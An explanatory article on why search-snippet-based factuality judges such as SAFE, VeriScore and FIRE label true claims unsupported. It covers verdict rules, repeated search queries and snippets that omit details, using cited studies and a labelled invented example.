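# Why factuality judges that read search snippets reject true claims

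## How does a judge that reads search snippets reach a verdict?

A factuality judge is a program that estimates how much of a language model's answer is true. Long answers usually mix correct and incorrect statements, so a single verdict on the whole answer wouldn't be very informative. Most judges therefore split the answer into claims, each a single checkable statement, and gather evidence on each one. A second language model then decides whether the evidence supports the claim. The share of claims the judge accepts is the answer's factual precision, which researchers use to compare models and to test methods for making them more accurate.

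FActScore (Sewon Min and colleagues, 2023) checked every claim in a generated biography against one Wikipedia page, so it rejects true claims when the supporting fact is only on another page. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty. FActScore rejects the claim that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate* because Flaherty's page does not mention it, even though the film's page does. In 2024, Jerry Wei and colleagues replaced the single page with Google Search in their Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE).

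Many later judges kept the search engine and its snippets, the short page extracts shown under each result's title. A snippet-based judge decides from these extracts without opening the pages. This design is still in everyday use. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes "decompose, retrieve, verify" as the pipeline on which existing evaluation relies, and its own method reads the top ten snippets of a search by default. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore, a snippet-based judge from 2024, as its main measure and runs it with GPT-5.

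### One answer, step by step

Suppose someone asks a chatbot who Ana Torvik was, and it replies: "Ana Torvik was a Norwegian engineer. She designed the Halden Street footbridge in Bergen, which opened in 1974. It is a lovely spot for a walk." The engineer, the bridge and the search results below are invented, but within the example every factual claim in the reply is true.

The judge first splits the reply into separate statements. A thorough splitter produces four: Torvik was a Norwegian engineer, she designed the bridge, it opened in 1974, and it is a lovely spot for a walk. The last is an opinion, and judges differ in how they handle it. SAFE uses FActScore's splitting prompt almost unchanged and extracts everything. In *VERISCORE*, the paper that introduced VeriScore, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) found that SAFE produced items such as "3.2 is a number" and cut one sentence about a museum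 into four overlapping claims, each of which counts separately in the score. VeriScore extracts only what its designers call verifiable claims, each describing a single event or state with the details of time and place needed to identify it. It would drop the remark about the walk and keep the other three claims.

Next, each claim has to make sense on its own. "She designed the footbridge" is useless as a search query because nothing in it identifies her. Vague pronouns were less of a problem for FActScore, where the Wikipedia page was already chosen, than they are for a judge that has to search the web. SAFE prompts a model once per claim to replace vague references with names. VeriScore avoids that step by giving the splitter context from the start: the question, up to three sentences before the one being split, and up to one after it. Either way, the third claim becomes "The Halden Street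 footbridge in Bergen opened in 1974."

SAFE then asks a model whether each claim is relevant to the question and discards those it judges irrelevant. Song and colleagues ran SAFE's extraction on five texts and found that this filter removed 11% of 211 claims, and that 58% of the removed claims were relevant. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) cites the same objection. A relevant claim discarded this way never gets a verdict, which is a different fault from a wrong verdict but also changes the score.

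Now the judge searches. One query and the results it returns make up a search round, and some judges run several rounds per claim. All the text retrieved for a claim forms its evidence list. For the claim about 1974, the list might contain these two snippets:

- "The Halden Street footbridge is a pedestrian bridge in central Bergen, designed by the engineer Ana Torvik. It links ..."
- "Ana Torvik (1931–2004), Norwegian engineer, known for a series of footbridges on the west coast ..."

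The page behind the first snippet gives the opening year in its fourth paragraph. The search engine has quoted the first.

A second model reads the claim next to the evidence list and labels it, usually as "supported" or "unsupported". With snippets like these, it accepts the claims about Torvik's profession and her design. The snippets contain nothing about 1974, so it labels that claim unsupported. The judge counts two supported claims out of three and gives the reply a factual precision of 0.67, even though the reply contains no factual errors.

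Some judges report more than precision, because a model could get perfect precision by stating only one safe fact. For each type of question, VeriScore sets a target K equal to the median number of claims per answer across all the models under test. For an answer with S supported claims and precision P, it computes recall as R = min(S/K, 1) and the score as 2PR/(P + R). It then reports the average score over all answers.

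### SAFE, VeriScore and FIRE

The three judges that recur in this literature follow the same outline and differ mainly in how they search.

According to Zhao and colleagues, who re-ran SAFE, a model writes a query, Google returns results, and SAFE keeps the snippets of the top three but discards their titles. SAFE does this a fixed number of times per claim, five by default, before a model reads everything and decides. The evidence list can hold fifteen snippets, though often fewer different ones, because the queries tend to repeat. Checking one answer took 28 minutes without parallel processing and cost about half a dollar.

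VeriScore searches Google once, using the claim, word for word, as the query. It adds the title, snippet and link of up to ten results to the evidence list. The links matter because the model is prompted to consider whether a result comes from a trustworthy source.

FIRE, which Xie, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *FIRE*, built partly in answer to SAFE, searches only when the model is unsure. It takes ready-made claims as input and leaves the splitting to others. At each step the model has the claim c, the evidence E collected so far and its own knowledge k from training, and it does one of two things:

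f(c, E, k) = a final answer, if the model is confident; a new search query, if it is not.

The evidence set E starts empty, so the model's first decision relies only on what it learned in training. If the model outputs a search request, FIRE adds the returned snippets to E and repeats the step. Once it reaches a set number of searches, FIRE switches to a prompt that requires a final answer based on whatever E contains.

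| | SAFE | VeriScore | FIRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | written by a model | the claim itself | written by a model when unsure |
| Search rounds per claim | five by default | one | from none up to a set limit |
| What the judge reads | snippets of the top three results per round | title, snippet and link of up to ten results | all snippets so far, plus the model's own knowledge |
| When it decides | after the last round | after the only round | as soon as it is confident |

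FIRE therefore judges from snippets only some of the time. On BingCheck, one of its test sets, GPT-4o-mini reached most of its verdicts without searching when the prompt let it write out its reasoning. In the footbridge example, FIRE might accept or reject the 1974 claim without searching, depending on whether the model recalls the year correctly. Improving the search would not prevent a mistaken rejection made this way.

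How much a judge searches depends heavily on its design. In *EAVer*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran all three designs on two collections of long answers and counted 106.9 searches per answer for SAFE, 37.7 for FIRE and 19.2 for VeriScore.

However, studies run the same judge with different settings, so a result reported for "SAFE" needs to include them. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, SAFE averages 94 claims and 94 searches per answer, or one search per claim instead of the default five. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) gives VeriScore the top five results instead of ten. The same paper's version of SAFE runs up to five rounds and also lets the model label the retrieved evidence irrelevant to a claim, which removes that claim from the score. Under that rule, the claim about 1974 could be removed, and the reply about Torvik would then score two out of two.

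### What "supported" requires

Song and colleagues spell out the verdict rule more exactly than most. They treat a claim c as a set of parts p₁, ..., pₙ. A part need not be a full statement: "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California, U.S." divides into the founding, the year and the place. Let E be the evidence list and e any one result in it. The claim is supported if and only if

for every p in c: some e in E supports p, and no e in E contradicts p.

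A claim can fail this test in three ways. The table lists them with the labels that human annotators gave 320 claims after reading each claim's search results.

| Outcome | Condition | Claims |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | every part has backing and none has a contradiction | 176 (55%) |
| Contradicted | some part has a contradiction and no backing | 9 (2.8%) |
| Inconclusive, no evidence | some part has neither | 128 (40%) |
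| Inconclusive, mixed evidence | some part has both | 7 (2.2%) |

Song and colleagues merged the last three rows into a single label, "unsupported", for the rest of their work because so few claims were directly contradicted. The merger also avoids having to choose between outcomes that can overlap, because a claim with one contradicted part and one part that no result mentions fits two rows. The merged label covers exactly the claims that fail the test for "supported". Zheng and colleagues also define the whole task with two labels, and Wang and colleagues fold "refuted" and "not enough information" into "not supported" for their main results. Some judges keep a third label for undecided claims.

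After merging, the label no longer distinguishes a refuted claim from a failed search. Of the 144 claims in the three failing rows, 128 (89%) are there because some part had no evidence either way, while 6% are there because the evidence contradicted them. A reader who takes "unsupported" to mean "false" will usually be mistaking a lack of evidence in the search results for evidence against the claim.

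The rule is also strict because the snippets must support every part of a claim. For illustration, if the snippets support each part of a true claim with a probability of 0.9, independently of the other parts, a claim with one part passes 90% of the time and a claim with four parts passes about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). In the footbridge example, the judge had good evidence for the bridge and the city but had to reject the claim because the snippets didn't confirm the year.

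FIRE's prompts direct the model to assess the statement's factual accuracy from the knowledge supplied, but they contain no such part-by-part test. Once the model reaches the search limit, it must choose between two labels, even if it has found nothing on the claim.

### False negatives, false positives and the standard behind them

With two labels and two possible states of the world, a verdict can go wrong in two ways.

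| | Judge's label: supported | Judge's label: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| The claim is true | correct | false negative |
| The claim is false | false positive | correct |

Recall on true claims is the share of true claims that the judge labels supported. The false negative rate is the share of true claims that it does not label supported, and the false positive rate is the share of false claims that it labels supported.

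Xie and colleagues report that on FacTool-QA, a set of 177 true and 56 false claims, SAFE with GPT-4o had a recall of 0.88 on the true claims and 0.77 on the false ones. It therefore rejected 12% of the true claims and accepted 23% of the false ones. Because the set contains three times as many true claims as false, the lower error rate on true claims still produced more errors, with about 21 true claims rejected and about 13 false ones accepted. About a third of the claims SAFE rejected were true. The models are from 2024, but the same arithmetic applies to any judge whose input is mostly accurate.

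The meaning of "positive" varies between papers and sometimes within one. Here, a positive is a claim that the judge labels supported. For tools meant to catch errors, a positive is often a caught error, which swaps the meanings of "false positive" and "false negative". In their introduction, Zhao and colleagues use "false negatives" for claims that a judge rejects because Wikipedia does not cover them, which matches the table. In an appendix, they warn that the note "Missing:", which Google prints under a result to list query words that the page lacks, often leads to "false positives". Yet in their own example, the note appears beside a true claim about the stage career of the Argentine actor Antonio Gasalla that SAFE wrongly rejected, which is a false negative in the usage here. Zheng and colleagues avoid this ambiguity with the term "False Support Rate", the share of claims with the reference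 label "unsupported" that the judge accepts. It corresponds to the false positive rate above if the reference labels are correct.

That condition matters because a verdict can be checked against either the snippets or the facts. In the footbridge example, the judge's verdict is correct given the snippets, which don't include the opening year that the rule requires. But it is wrong about the claim itself, since the bridge did open in 1974. A judge that remembered the year from training and accepted the claim would be right about the bridge but would have chosen the wrong label for the snippets.

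Song and colleagues had annotators read the same search results as the automatic judge, and the best prompted model reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.841 against the annotators' labels. Zhao and colleagues let three annotators use the whole Internet to check 786 claims from generated biographies, and SAFE agreed with their majority vote on 84.48% of the claims. Although the two figures are similar, the first measures how well a model reads snippets, while the second also reflects search failures.

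Search snippets can omit evidence that appears on the full page, as happened in one case from VeriScore's annotation. The claim was "Google Angular supports dependency injection", Angular being a software framework. The annotators marked it inconclusive because none of the snippets mentioned that Google maintains Angular. That was the right verdict given the snippets, but a notice at the end of one of the retrieved pages confirmed that Google maintains it.

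From here on, "false negative" and "false positive" mean verdicts that are wrong about whether the claim is true. A true claim labelled unsupported is a false negative even if the judge read its snippets perfectly, because people use the score to learn whether the answer was accurate.

This standard is harder to apply than the other, since someone first has to establish the truth. The Angular claim was one of 15 inconclusive claims that Song and colleagues picked at random and followed up. Two were too vague to check, and Angular was the only one that a full page confirmed. Further searching found a weak contradiction for one of the remaining 12 but settled none of the other 11, so nobody can count those 11 as false negatives or correct rejections. The choice of test claims can hide such cases. For two of their four test sets, Xie and colleagues left out every claim originally labeled "not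 supported" and kept those with a clearer answer, so we can learn little from their figures for these sets about claims that are hard to document.

Expert labels can also be wrong. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) gave PhD-level specialists technical statements to check in their own fields, and hid claims with known answers among them. Working unaided, the specialists got 60.8% of the hidden claims right. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% over four rounds of reviewing evidence that AI verifiers had submitted against the existing labels. A few careful people with a web browser can reliably check a birth date or a film credit, but when a judge seems to have rejected a true research claim, the error may be in the reference label.

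## Why do repeated searches bring back the same text?

SAFE runs five search rounds per claim so that later rounds can find what earlier ones missed. In the footbridge example, the first round might return only general descriptions of the bridge, while the third finds a newspaper report of its opening in 1974. But later rounds often return nothing new, because the model tends to write nearly the same query again and the search engine tends to return the same top pages even when the wording changes.

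### The "City of God" case

In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a generated biography of the Brazilian actor Jonathan Haagensen correctly says that the film *City of God* received four Academy Award nominations. SAFE checked this claim with its usual five rounds. The printed results for rounds one, two and five are identical, and each appears to contain two extracts. The first opens with "75 wins & 50 nominations" and then mentions the Academy Awards, the director Fernando Meirelles and a 2004 Oscar nomination. The second is a fragment of a list of the film's awards that stops after "Best Director".

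The figure of 50 is the film's total nominations across all awards, but the words "Academy Awards, USA" come right after it. SAFE misread it as 50 Academy Award nominations and rejected the claim. A more careful reader would have avoided that mistake but still could not have confirmed the claim, because the number four does not appear in the extracts.

Zhao and colleagues ran their own judge, Bi-Level Atomic Fact Evaluation (BAFE), on the same claim. BAFE compares a claim with a Wikipedia page and, if the page does not support it, makes a single Google search and reads the titles and snippets of the top five results. Its one query returned five different results:

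| Source | What the snippet contains |
|---|---|
| IMDb | the same "75 wins & 50 nominations" line that SAFE found |
| Filmaffinity | a partial list of nominations, starting with Best Director |
| Wikipedia | four nominations at the 76th Academy Awards |
| Fandom | the Oscar nominations by category |
| Screen Daily | "four key Oscar nominations" |

SAFE's five rounds could return up to fifteen snippets, but the three rounds shown returned only the same two extracts. These seem to come from the first two pages in BAFE's results. The Wikipedia snippet that settles the claim was third in those results, and BAFE accepted the claim.

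The comparison does not isolate the effect of repetition, because BAFE also wrote a different query, read titles as well as snippets, and took five results from its search, while SAFE takes three per round. Zhao and colleagues chose the case as an illustration. They report seeing "many duplicate search results" in SAFE but do not give a count.

In the *City of God* results, Google's note on missing query words reads "Missing: count" in all three rounds. Every query therefore contained "count", and the model had probably written much the same query each time. For the actor Antonio Gasalla, the notes list "career", "plays" and "performances" in the first round and include "theater" in the second. Those queries must have differed, yet Google returned the same short descriptions of Gasalla, with only a little new text.

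### Models write the same query again

Xie and colleagues noticed the problem while building FIRE in 2024. They prompted models to write queries that would "obtain new information not already present in the KNOWLEDGE", meaning the evidence collected so far. In preliminary tests, models still wrote repetitive queries, and the system sent identical ones to the search engine. Xie and colleagues did not report how often this happened, but they later tested stopping rules and prompts for more varied queries.

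One reason may be that the prompt has a place for the claim and the evidence but none for earlier queries. If a round returns nothing new, the model receives almost the same input and is likely to produce almost the same query, which again returns nothing new. Claims are also short, so there are few natural ways to search for one. *FactBench* (2024) describes another judge that searches in several rounds. Its prompt includes the earlier queries and their results, along with an instruction to explain how each new query builds on previous ones.

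*Agentic Search in the Wild* (Ning, Long and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent measurements from search agents, which are language models that answer a question by searching, reading the results and deciding whether to search again. The study analysed 14.44 million requests that such agents sent to an open research search service between June and December 2025. A model labelled a sample of about 339,000 steps from one query to the next, and in 32% of them the second query was identical or nearly identical to the first. The share was 18% in sessions that called for more complex reasoning and 34% in fact-finding sessions, where it rose to 43% by the ninth step. The logs do not show which models wrote the queries, or whether agents repeated them because they were stuck or because they were deliberately double-checking.

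Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delegation*, had four known models look up simple facts on Google, such as a book's release year or a country's economic growth. Of 5,577 pairs of consecutive queries about the same item, 9% were the same search reworded. For example, one model searched for "Turkey real GDP growth 2025" and then "2025 real GDP growth Turkey". Qwen3-30B repeated searches most often, reaching 31% of pairs on one of the four datasets.

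GPT-5 repeated 8% of its queries when it searched directly and 19% when it passed the work to helper agents. Each helper started without a record of earlier searches, and GPT-5 often assigned the same task again. This fits the explanation that models repeat queries when they cannot see the old ones, but the other three models repeated queries about as often with helpers as without.

*Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (Liu and Zhu, 2026) reports the lowest rates of repeated queries. Liu and Zhu tested six agents on difficult research questions and counted a query as a repeat when its Jaccard score with the previous query was at least 0.85. This score is the number of words the two queries share divided by the number of distinct words across both. The most accurate agent, GLM 5.1, had a repeat rate of 0.0%, and the least accurate, gpt-oss-120b, had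 the highest, at 5.0%.

| Study | Queries from | What counts as a repeat | Share of consecutive pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ning and colleagues | unknown agents, 2025 | identical or nearly identical, as labelled by a model | 32% |
| Stojanovska and colleagues | four known models | same search with different word order, formatting or synonyms, as labelled by a model | 9% |
| Liu and Zhu | six known agents | Jaccard score of at least 0.85 | 0–5% |

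The rates vary partly because the definitions differ. A strict word-overlap threshold misses a query that the model has reworded with synonyms, while a model acting as labeller can catch it. The tasks and agents also differ, so the table doesn't give a single rate for factuality judges. The lookups by Stojanovska and colleagues are the closest match, because they concern single facts and use Google. But their agents searched again only when they chose to, while SAFE by default has to write five queries even if the first was already right, so SAFE's rate could be higher.

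### Different queries, same results

Better wording helps only if the search engine returns different pages for it, and search engines try to look past differences in wording. According to Google's *How AI powers great search results*, the company's systems match the broader concepts in a query with those in a page. This helps a person who can't think of the right term, but it hinders a judge that rewords a query to find new pages, because "Halden Street footbridge opening year" and "when did the Halden Street bridge open" express the same concept.

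An ordinary search interface also ranks pages for the current query alone, with no account of what earlier rounds returned. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ITER*, measured the consequence in 26,482 search histories from one agent, Tongyi-DeepResearch, working with four different retrieval systems. The agent did reword its queries, but they stayed close in meaning. On a similarity scale where 1 means the same direction of meaning, consecutive queries averaged 0.66, against 0.24 for queries from unrelated histories. The number of documents in the top ten that the agent had not seen before fell steadily:

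| Search | New documents in the top ten |
|---|---|
| First | 10.0 |
| Second | 7.6 |
| Third | 6.6 |
| Eighth and later | 3.9 on average |

Repeats also tend to appear near the top. Of the documents the agent had opened, 55% came back in a later search, and 70% of these reappearances were in the first three positions. This matters for SAFE, which reads only the top three results. A judge that reads ten has a better chance of finding something new. Chen and colleagues built a search tool that takes the top hundred candidates, removes everything returned earlier and shows the agent the best ten that remain, listing repeats separately.

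In the logs of Ning and colleagues, the overlap between the documents returned for consecutive queries depended on how the query changed. The average Jaccard score was 0.78 after a near-duplicate query, which means that two lists of ten would share between eight and nine documents. The score fell to 0.23 when the new query added a constraint, and to 0.07, or one to two shared documents, when it moved to a different aspect of the topic. A query for the architect's other work or the city's bridge register is therefore more likely to bring in new pages than another phrasing of the question about the opening year.

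Both sets of results come from searches over fixed document collections. Google's index is far larger and its ranking works differently, so the exact rates may be different there. The Gasalla results show the effect occurring on Google, but only in one case.

New pages can also repeat old information. *Scaling Retrieval Augmented Generation with RAG Fusion* (2026) describes a company system that searches its knowledge base with both the original query and a rewritten one. For two of the test prompts, the two result lists barely overlapped (a Jaccard score of about 0.09), yet many of the additional passages repeated the same ideas. The same can happen on the web when several sites copy a film's description from one source, so a judge might find ten pages that all contain the same description.

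### What repetition costs in coverage

Suppose that one search round has a probability p of finding the key detail, the piece of information without which the claim cannot be confirmed. If m rounds are independent of one another, the probability that at least one finds it is

1 − (1 − p)^m.

With p = 0.3, five independent rounds find the detail with a probability of 1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83. Five identical rounds all succeed or all fail together, so their probability stays at 0.3. If the judge accepts a true claim exactly when it has the key detail, its false negative rate is 17% in the first case and 70% in the second, for the same number of searches. The cases in between look like this:

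| Different rounds out of five | Probability of finding the key detail |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.83 |

The same approach gives a rough idea of how much repeated queries alone would cost. Let r be the chance that a round after the first merely repeats an earlier one, and let all other rounds be independent. The probability of finding the detail in five rounds is then

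1 − (1 − p)(1 − p + pr)⁴.

With p = 0.3, a repeat rate of 9% lowers the result from 0.83 to 0.80, and a rate of 32% lowers it to 0.72. Repeated queries at these rates would still leave most of the benefit of five rounds. Most of that benefit disappears only when nearly every later round returns no new text, as in the *City of God* case, or when the search engine returns the same pages for different queries.

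Even 0.83 is optimistic for most judges, because some claims are easier to document than others. An average of 0.3 could mean that any reasonable search settles 30% of the claims and no search settles the rest. Five different rounds would then still find the key detail for only 30% of them. Real searches seem to lie between these extremes. Liu and Zhu found that 78% to 94% of their agents' searches, depending on the agent, added no relevant document that the agent had not already found. Few of those searches repeated an earlier query, and agents that missed the evidence early rarely found it later. Between 50% and 70% of all searches returned nothing relevant, and another 20% to 29% returned relevant documents, but only ones the agent had already found.

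Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* that follow-up searches did not recover the accuracy lost when they moved from small collections of relevant passages to full collections. A judge could do better than with independent searches only if it deliberately aimed each query at places the previous ones had not covered.

### Measuring distinct evidence in a log

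Anyone who has a judge's search log can measure the repetition directly. For each claim, count all the snippets that the rounds returned (n), then count how many remain after removing repeated text (d). The share of distinct evidence is d/n. Here is an invented log for the claim that the Halden Street footbridge opened in 1974, with a letter for each different snippet:

| Round | Snippets | New snippets | Share already seen |
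|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | A, B, C | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | B, A, D | 1 | 0.67 |
| 4 | A, B, C | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | A, C, D | 0 | 1 |

The log contains fifteen snippets but only four different ones, so the share of distinct evidence is 0.27. In the three printed rounds of the *City of God* case, SAFE has two distinct extracts out of six (0.33), while BAFE has five out of five.

The last column uses a formula from *StepSearch* (2025), a method for training search agents that penalises them for retrieving the same documents again. The penalty for each round is the fraction of its documents that earlier rounds had already returned. If every round returns the same number of snippets and no round contains duplicates, the share of distinct evidence equals one minus the average penalty. Unlike the overall share, the column also shows the round at which searching stopped being useful.

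*LeTS* (2025), another training method, uses the Jaccard score between the document sets of two rounds. Scores between pairs of rounds can understate repetition. In the invented log, round five adds nothing new, because A and C had appeared in round one and D in round three, yet it scores only 0.5 against each of the four earlier rounds. For a judge that reads all the evidence together, each round should be compared with everything retrieved so far.

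Both formulas count documents, but a snippet-based judge reads extracts, so it is better to count by text. Two sites can carry the same sentence, and one page can yield different extracts for different queries. Comparing snippets requires first removing the "Missing:" notes and the "Show results with:" links that follow them. Otherwise, the same description of Gasalla would count as two pieces of evidence because the notes attached to it differ.

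Exact matching misses repeated snippets that differ by a word or are cut off at different points. A similarity threshold catches these but can also merge "opened in 1974" with "opened in 1947", which the judge must distinguish. A cautious approach is to report the share of repeated snippets under both methods and read the pairs where they disagree. Logging the queries as well shows whether a repeated result followed a repeated query or a new one.

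The share should be reported with the number of distinct snippets, because VeriScore searches once per claim and its share will usually be close to 1 even if the search returns only two results. A high share also doesn't mean the text is useful. In the original footbridge example, the two snippets are completely different, but neither mentions 1974.

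## Why does a true claim fail when the snippets leave out a detail?

A judge can find the right page and still reject a true claim, because it reads only the few dozen words the search engine extracts from that page. The judge rejected the claim about the footbridge's opening year for this reason.

### How a search engine fills a snippet

Snippets help people decide whether to open a search result. Google builds them automatically to show the content that "best relates to a user's specific search", according to its guide for website owners, *Control your snippets in search results*.

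The passage most similar to a search query doesn't always confirm the claim being checked. A search for the footbridge's opening year contains the name of the street, the city and the word "footbridge", and so does the first sentence of the page. The sentence with the answer might be "It opened in the spring of 1974", which shares far fewer words with the query. The guide doesn't explain how Google weighs such matches.

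Some omissions have nothing to do with the query. Google sometimes shows a summary written by the page's owner, which the guide compares to a pitch. Owners can also limit a snippet's length or exclude parts of a page from it, and Google shortens long summaries to fit the screen. In *FaStfact*, Wan, Tan and colleagues (2025) put the usual length at 20 to 40 tokens (words or pieces of words). They argue that such short extracts often lead judges to inconclusive verdicts even when the web has enough information, but they give only one example and do not measure how often this happens.

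### A stage career that no snippet describes

Zhao and colleagues examined a biography of Antonio Gasalla, which correctly says that he "has appeared in numerous plays" throughout his career. SAFE's snippets gave his date of birth, described him as an actor, comedian and theatre director, and listed film and television titles such as *The Truce*. None of the printed snippets mentioned a stage role, and SAFE labelled the claim unsupported.

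BAFE accepted it after reading Gasalla's Wikipedia page. The page describes his training at a drama conservatory and his start in Buenos Aires theatre as an understudy in 1964. Two years later he starred with Carlos Perciavalle in the café-concert *Help Valentino!*, and they became two of the best-known performers in that genre.

Even these paragraphs do not state that Gasalla appeared in numerous plays. The excerpt that Zhao and colleagues print names only one stage production, so a reader has to infer the rest from its description of a theatrical career. A better snippet might not have been enough, because the support is spread over several sentences. The study's human annotators could make such inferences because their instructions allowed them to accept a statement that the available information strongly implied. A judge that requires an explicit statement would probably reject the claim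 even if it were given the Wikipedia page.

### One missing part is enough

Under VeriScore's verdict rule, the evidence must support every part of a claim, so silence on one part makes the whole claim unsupported. Suppose that a true claim has n parts and that the snippets confirm each part with probability q, independently of the others. The judge then accepts the claim with probability qⁿ:

| Parts in the claim | q = 0.8 | q = 0.9 | q = 0.95 |
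|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| 2 | 64% | 81% | 90% |
| 3 | 51% | 73% | 86% |
| 4 | 41% | 66% | 81% |
| 5 | 33% | 59% | 77% |

If a true claim has four parts and the snippets confirm each one independently with probability q = 0.8, they confirm all four in 0.8⁴ = 41% of cases. The judge rejects the claim in the other 59%. To accept 90% of true four-part claims, it would need snippets that confirm each part with a probability of about 0.974.

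Treating the details as independent is a simplification, because a newspaper report might give a bridge's name, designer and opening year in the same sentence, so a snippet that contains one detail often contains the others. If the four details always appeared together or not at all, the judge would accept 80% of the claims however many parts they had. For most real claims, the acceptance rate is probably between 41% and 80%.

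The result also depends on how the judge splits the answer. If it split the four-part claim into four separate claims, it would accept 80% of them on average, using the same snippets. But some claims do not divide cleanly. Song and colleagues give the example of a claim that Chuck Norris's victory at a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation as one of the world's best martial artists. Evidence of the victory and the reputation does not establish that one strengthened the other. That connection is a third part of the claim, and fewer pages are likely to state it. If the snippets confirm each of the two facts with probability 0.8 and the connection with probability 0.3, the claim passes 19% of the time.

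### What people found when they read the snippets

The human study behind VeriScore shows how often this happens when people rather than a model read the search results. Song and colleagues sampled 320 claims that GPT-4 had extracted from model answers on a range of subjects, and collected up to ten Google results for each. Three annotators all labelled the same 50 claims, and each labelled another 90 alone. They first decided whether each result supported the claim, contradicted it or did neither, then gave a verdict on the claim as a whole. All three agreed on 82% of the shared claims, and two of the three agreed on another 14%.

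They found full support for just over half of the claims. Of the 144 that failed, the evidence contradicted only 9, and most of the rest failed because the evidence didn't cover some part of the claim. These figures don't give a false negative rate, because nobody established which of the other 135 were true.

Song and colleagues also counted how often the result at each rank was informative, meaning that it supported or contradicted the claim. The share was 35.6% for the first result, over 30% for each of the next four, between 27.0% and 29.2% for the sixth to ninth, and 13.3% for the tenth. A typical claim therefore had about three informative results out of ten, with about one in the top three. A judge that reads only three results, as SAFE does in each round, misses many that are almost as useful as the ones it reads.

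The annotators marked claims inconclusive for two main reasons. Some claims were too vague to check, such as one about an unnamed "systematic review" published in a certain journal in 2019. For others, the search results left out part of the claim or the connection between its parts. One such claim was that Stanford University's Persuasive Technology Lab set out to create positive behaviour change. Only the seventh of the ten snippets mentions the lab by that name, and it cuts off partway through the lab's purpose ("to research how tech products ..."). Several others describe Stanford's Behavior Design Lab, which is the same lab under a later name, but a reader would have to know that to connect them. Even with that connection, the claim would be doubtful, because one snippet suggests that the focus on healthy behaviour came after the work on persuasive technology.

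### Is the missing detail on the page?

A better extract can supply the missing detail only if a page that the search found contains it. *Give Me More Details* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) compared search snippets with full documents as evidence for 100 claims that professional fact-checkers had already investigated. Student annotators, who were given the correct verdict, judged whether each kind of evidence was sufficient to reach it. Other annotators then tried to work out the verdict themselves.

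| | Snippets | Full documents |
|---|---|---|
| Enough information to check the claim | 46% | 82% |
| Unrelated to the claim or containing irrelevant text | 37% | 78% |
| Correct verdicts by people | 40% | 71% |

The snippets could not settle 54 of every 100 claims. For 36 of those, or two thirds, the full documents contained the missing information, assuming they were sufficient wherever the snippets were. The accuracy figures look low partly because the annotators had to choose among seven verdicts, including "mostly true" and "partly true", rather than two. Documents also contain more irrelevant text, which Hu and colleagues suggest is why accuracy rose less than the share of claims with sufficient evidence.

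The two-thirds figure may not hold for judges of model answers. Fact-checkers publish verdicts on claims they have found evidence for, and the annotators in the 2023 study knew those verdicts. A language model can produce a claim that nobody has written about, so no page can supply the missing detail.

A larger and more recent dataset suggests that many claims from model answers remain unsettled even when people can read whole pages. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, collected 1,913 claims from eleven models' answers to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media. Three professional annotators checked each claim against up to ten web pages from approved sites. They found support for 48.6% of the claims, refuted 13.1%, and could do neither for 29.2%. The rest were opinions or other statements that nobody could check. Only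 two claims had no page to inspect, so empty searches rarely explain why a claim remained unsettled.

Of the checkable claims in that dataset that annotators did not find supported, the evidence refuted 31%, compared with 6% in VeriScore's study. Full pages may have helped the annotators catch errors they would have missed with only snippets. But the models may also have made more false claims because the questions were about misinformation.

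A model with access to a page may still not read far enough into it. *PaperAsk* (2025) gave chatbots links to research papers and had them check three claims at a time. GPT-5 failed on 12%, Gemini on 14% and GPT-4o on 18%, and they tended to fail when the relevant detail came late in the paper. When given the full text directly, they failed on 1% to 3%. The chatbots often stopped after the abstract or introduction, so their problem seems similar to that of a judge that reads only snippets.

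### Which claims suffer most

Claims that summarise a career or a historical development are especially prone to this failure, as the Gasalla case shows. Song and colleagues examined 80 claims, half supported and half unsupported, from GPT-4o's answers to general questions and its continuations of non-fiction books. The supported claims resembled encyclopedia entries and often matched a snippet almost word for word. The unsupported ones included a claim that a commander's leadership and "strategic acumen" had made a field manoeuvre a success, and another that Germany was keeping its competitive edge. A reader would have to gather evidence for such claims from many documents.

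Another group of claims connects two facts that pages usually discuss separately. For example, GPT-4o wrote that Japanese people had encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, which began in 1868. None of the snippets mentioned stuffed tigers and the Meiji era together, so the judge labelled the claim unsupported. Song and colleagues then searched extensively and found no evidence for or against it. The claim may be true, but their search doesn't show that the judge's label was a false negative.

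Claims with several parts are more common outside biographies. In samples of 200 claims each, those from FActScore's biographies averaged 7 words, while those from answers to general questions averaged 12. Longer claims tend to have more parts, so the snippets are more likely to leave one out.

The subject of the claim also matters. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, measured how often at least one of up to ten Brave Search snippets contained the detail needed to confirm a fact. They chose 223 facts that had changed in 2026, so that models could not answer from training alone, and ran one search for each.

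| Kind of fact | Detail in at least one snippet |
|---|---|
| Deaths of well-known people | 39 of 43 (91%) |
| Company finances and stock listings | 45 of 50 (90%) |
| Athletes' changes of club | 34 of 47 (72%) |
| Changes of senior company officers | 9 of 13 (69%) |
| New cancer classifications of chemicals | 4 of 8 (50%) |
| New clauses in US drug labels | 5 of 62 (8%) |

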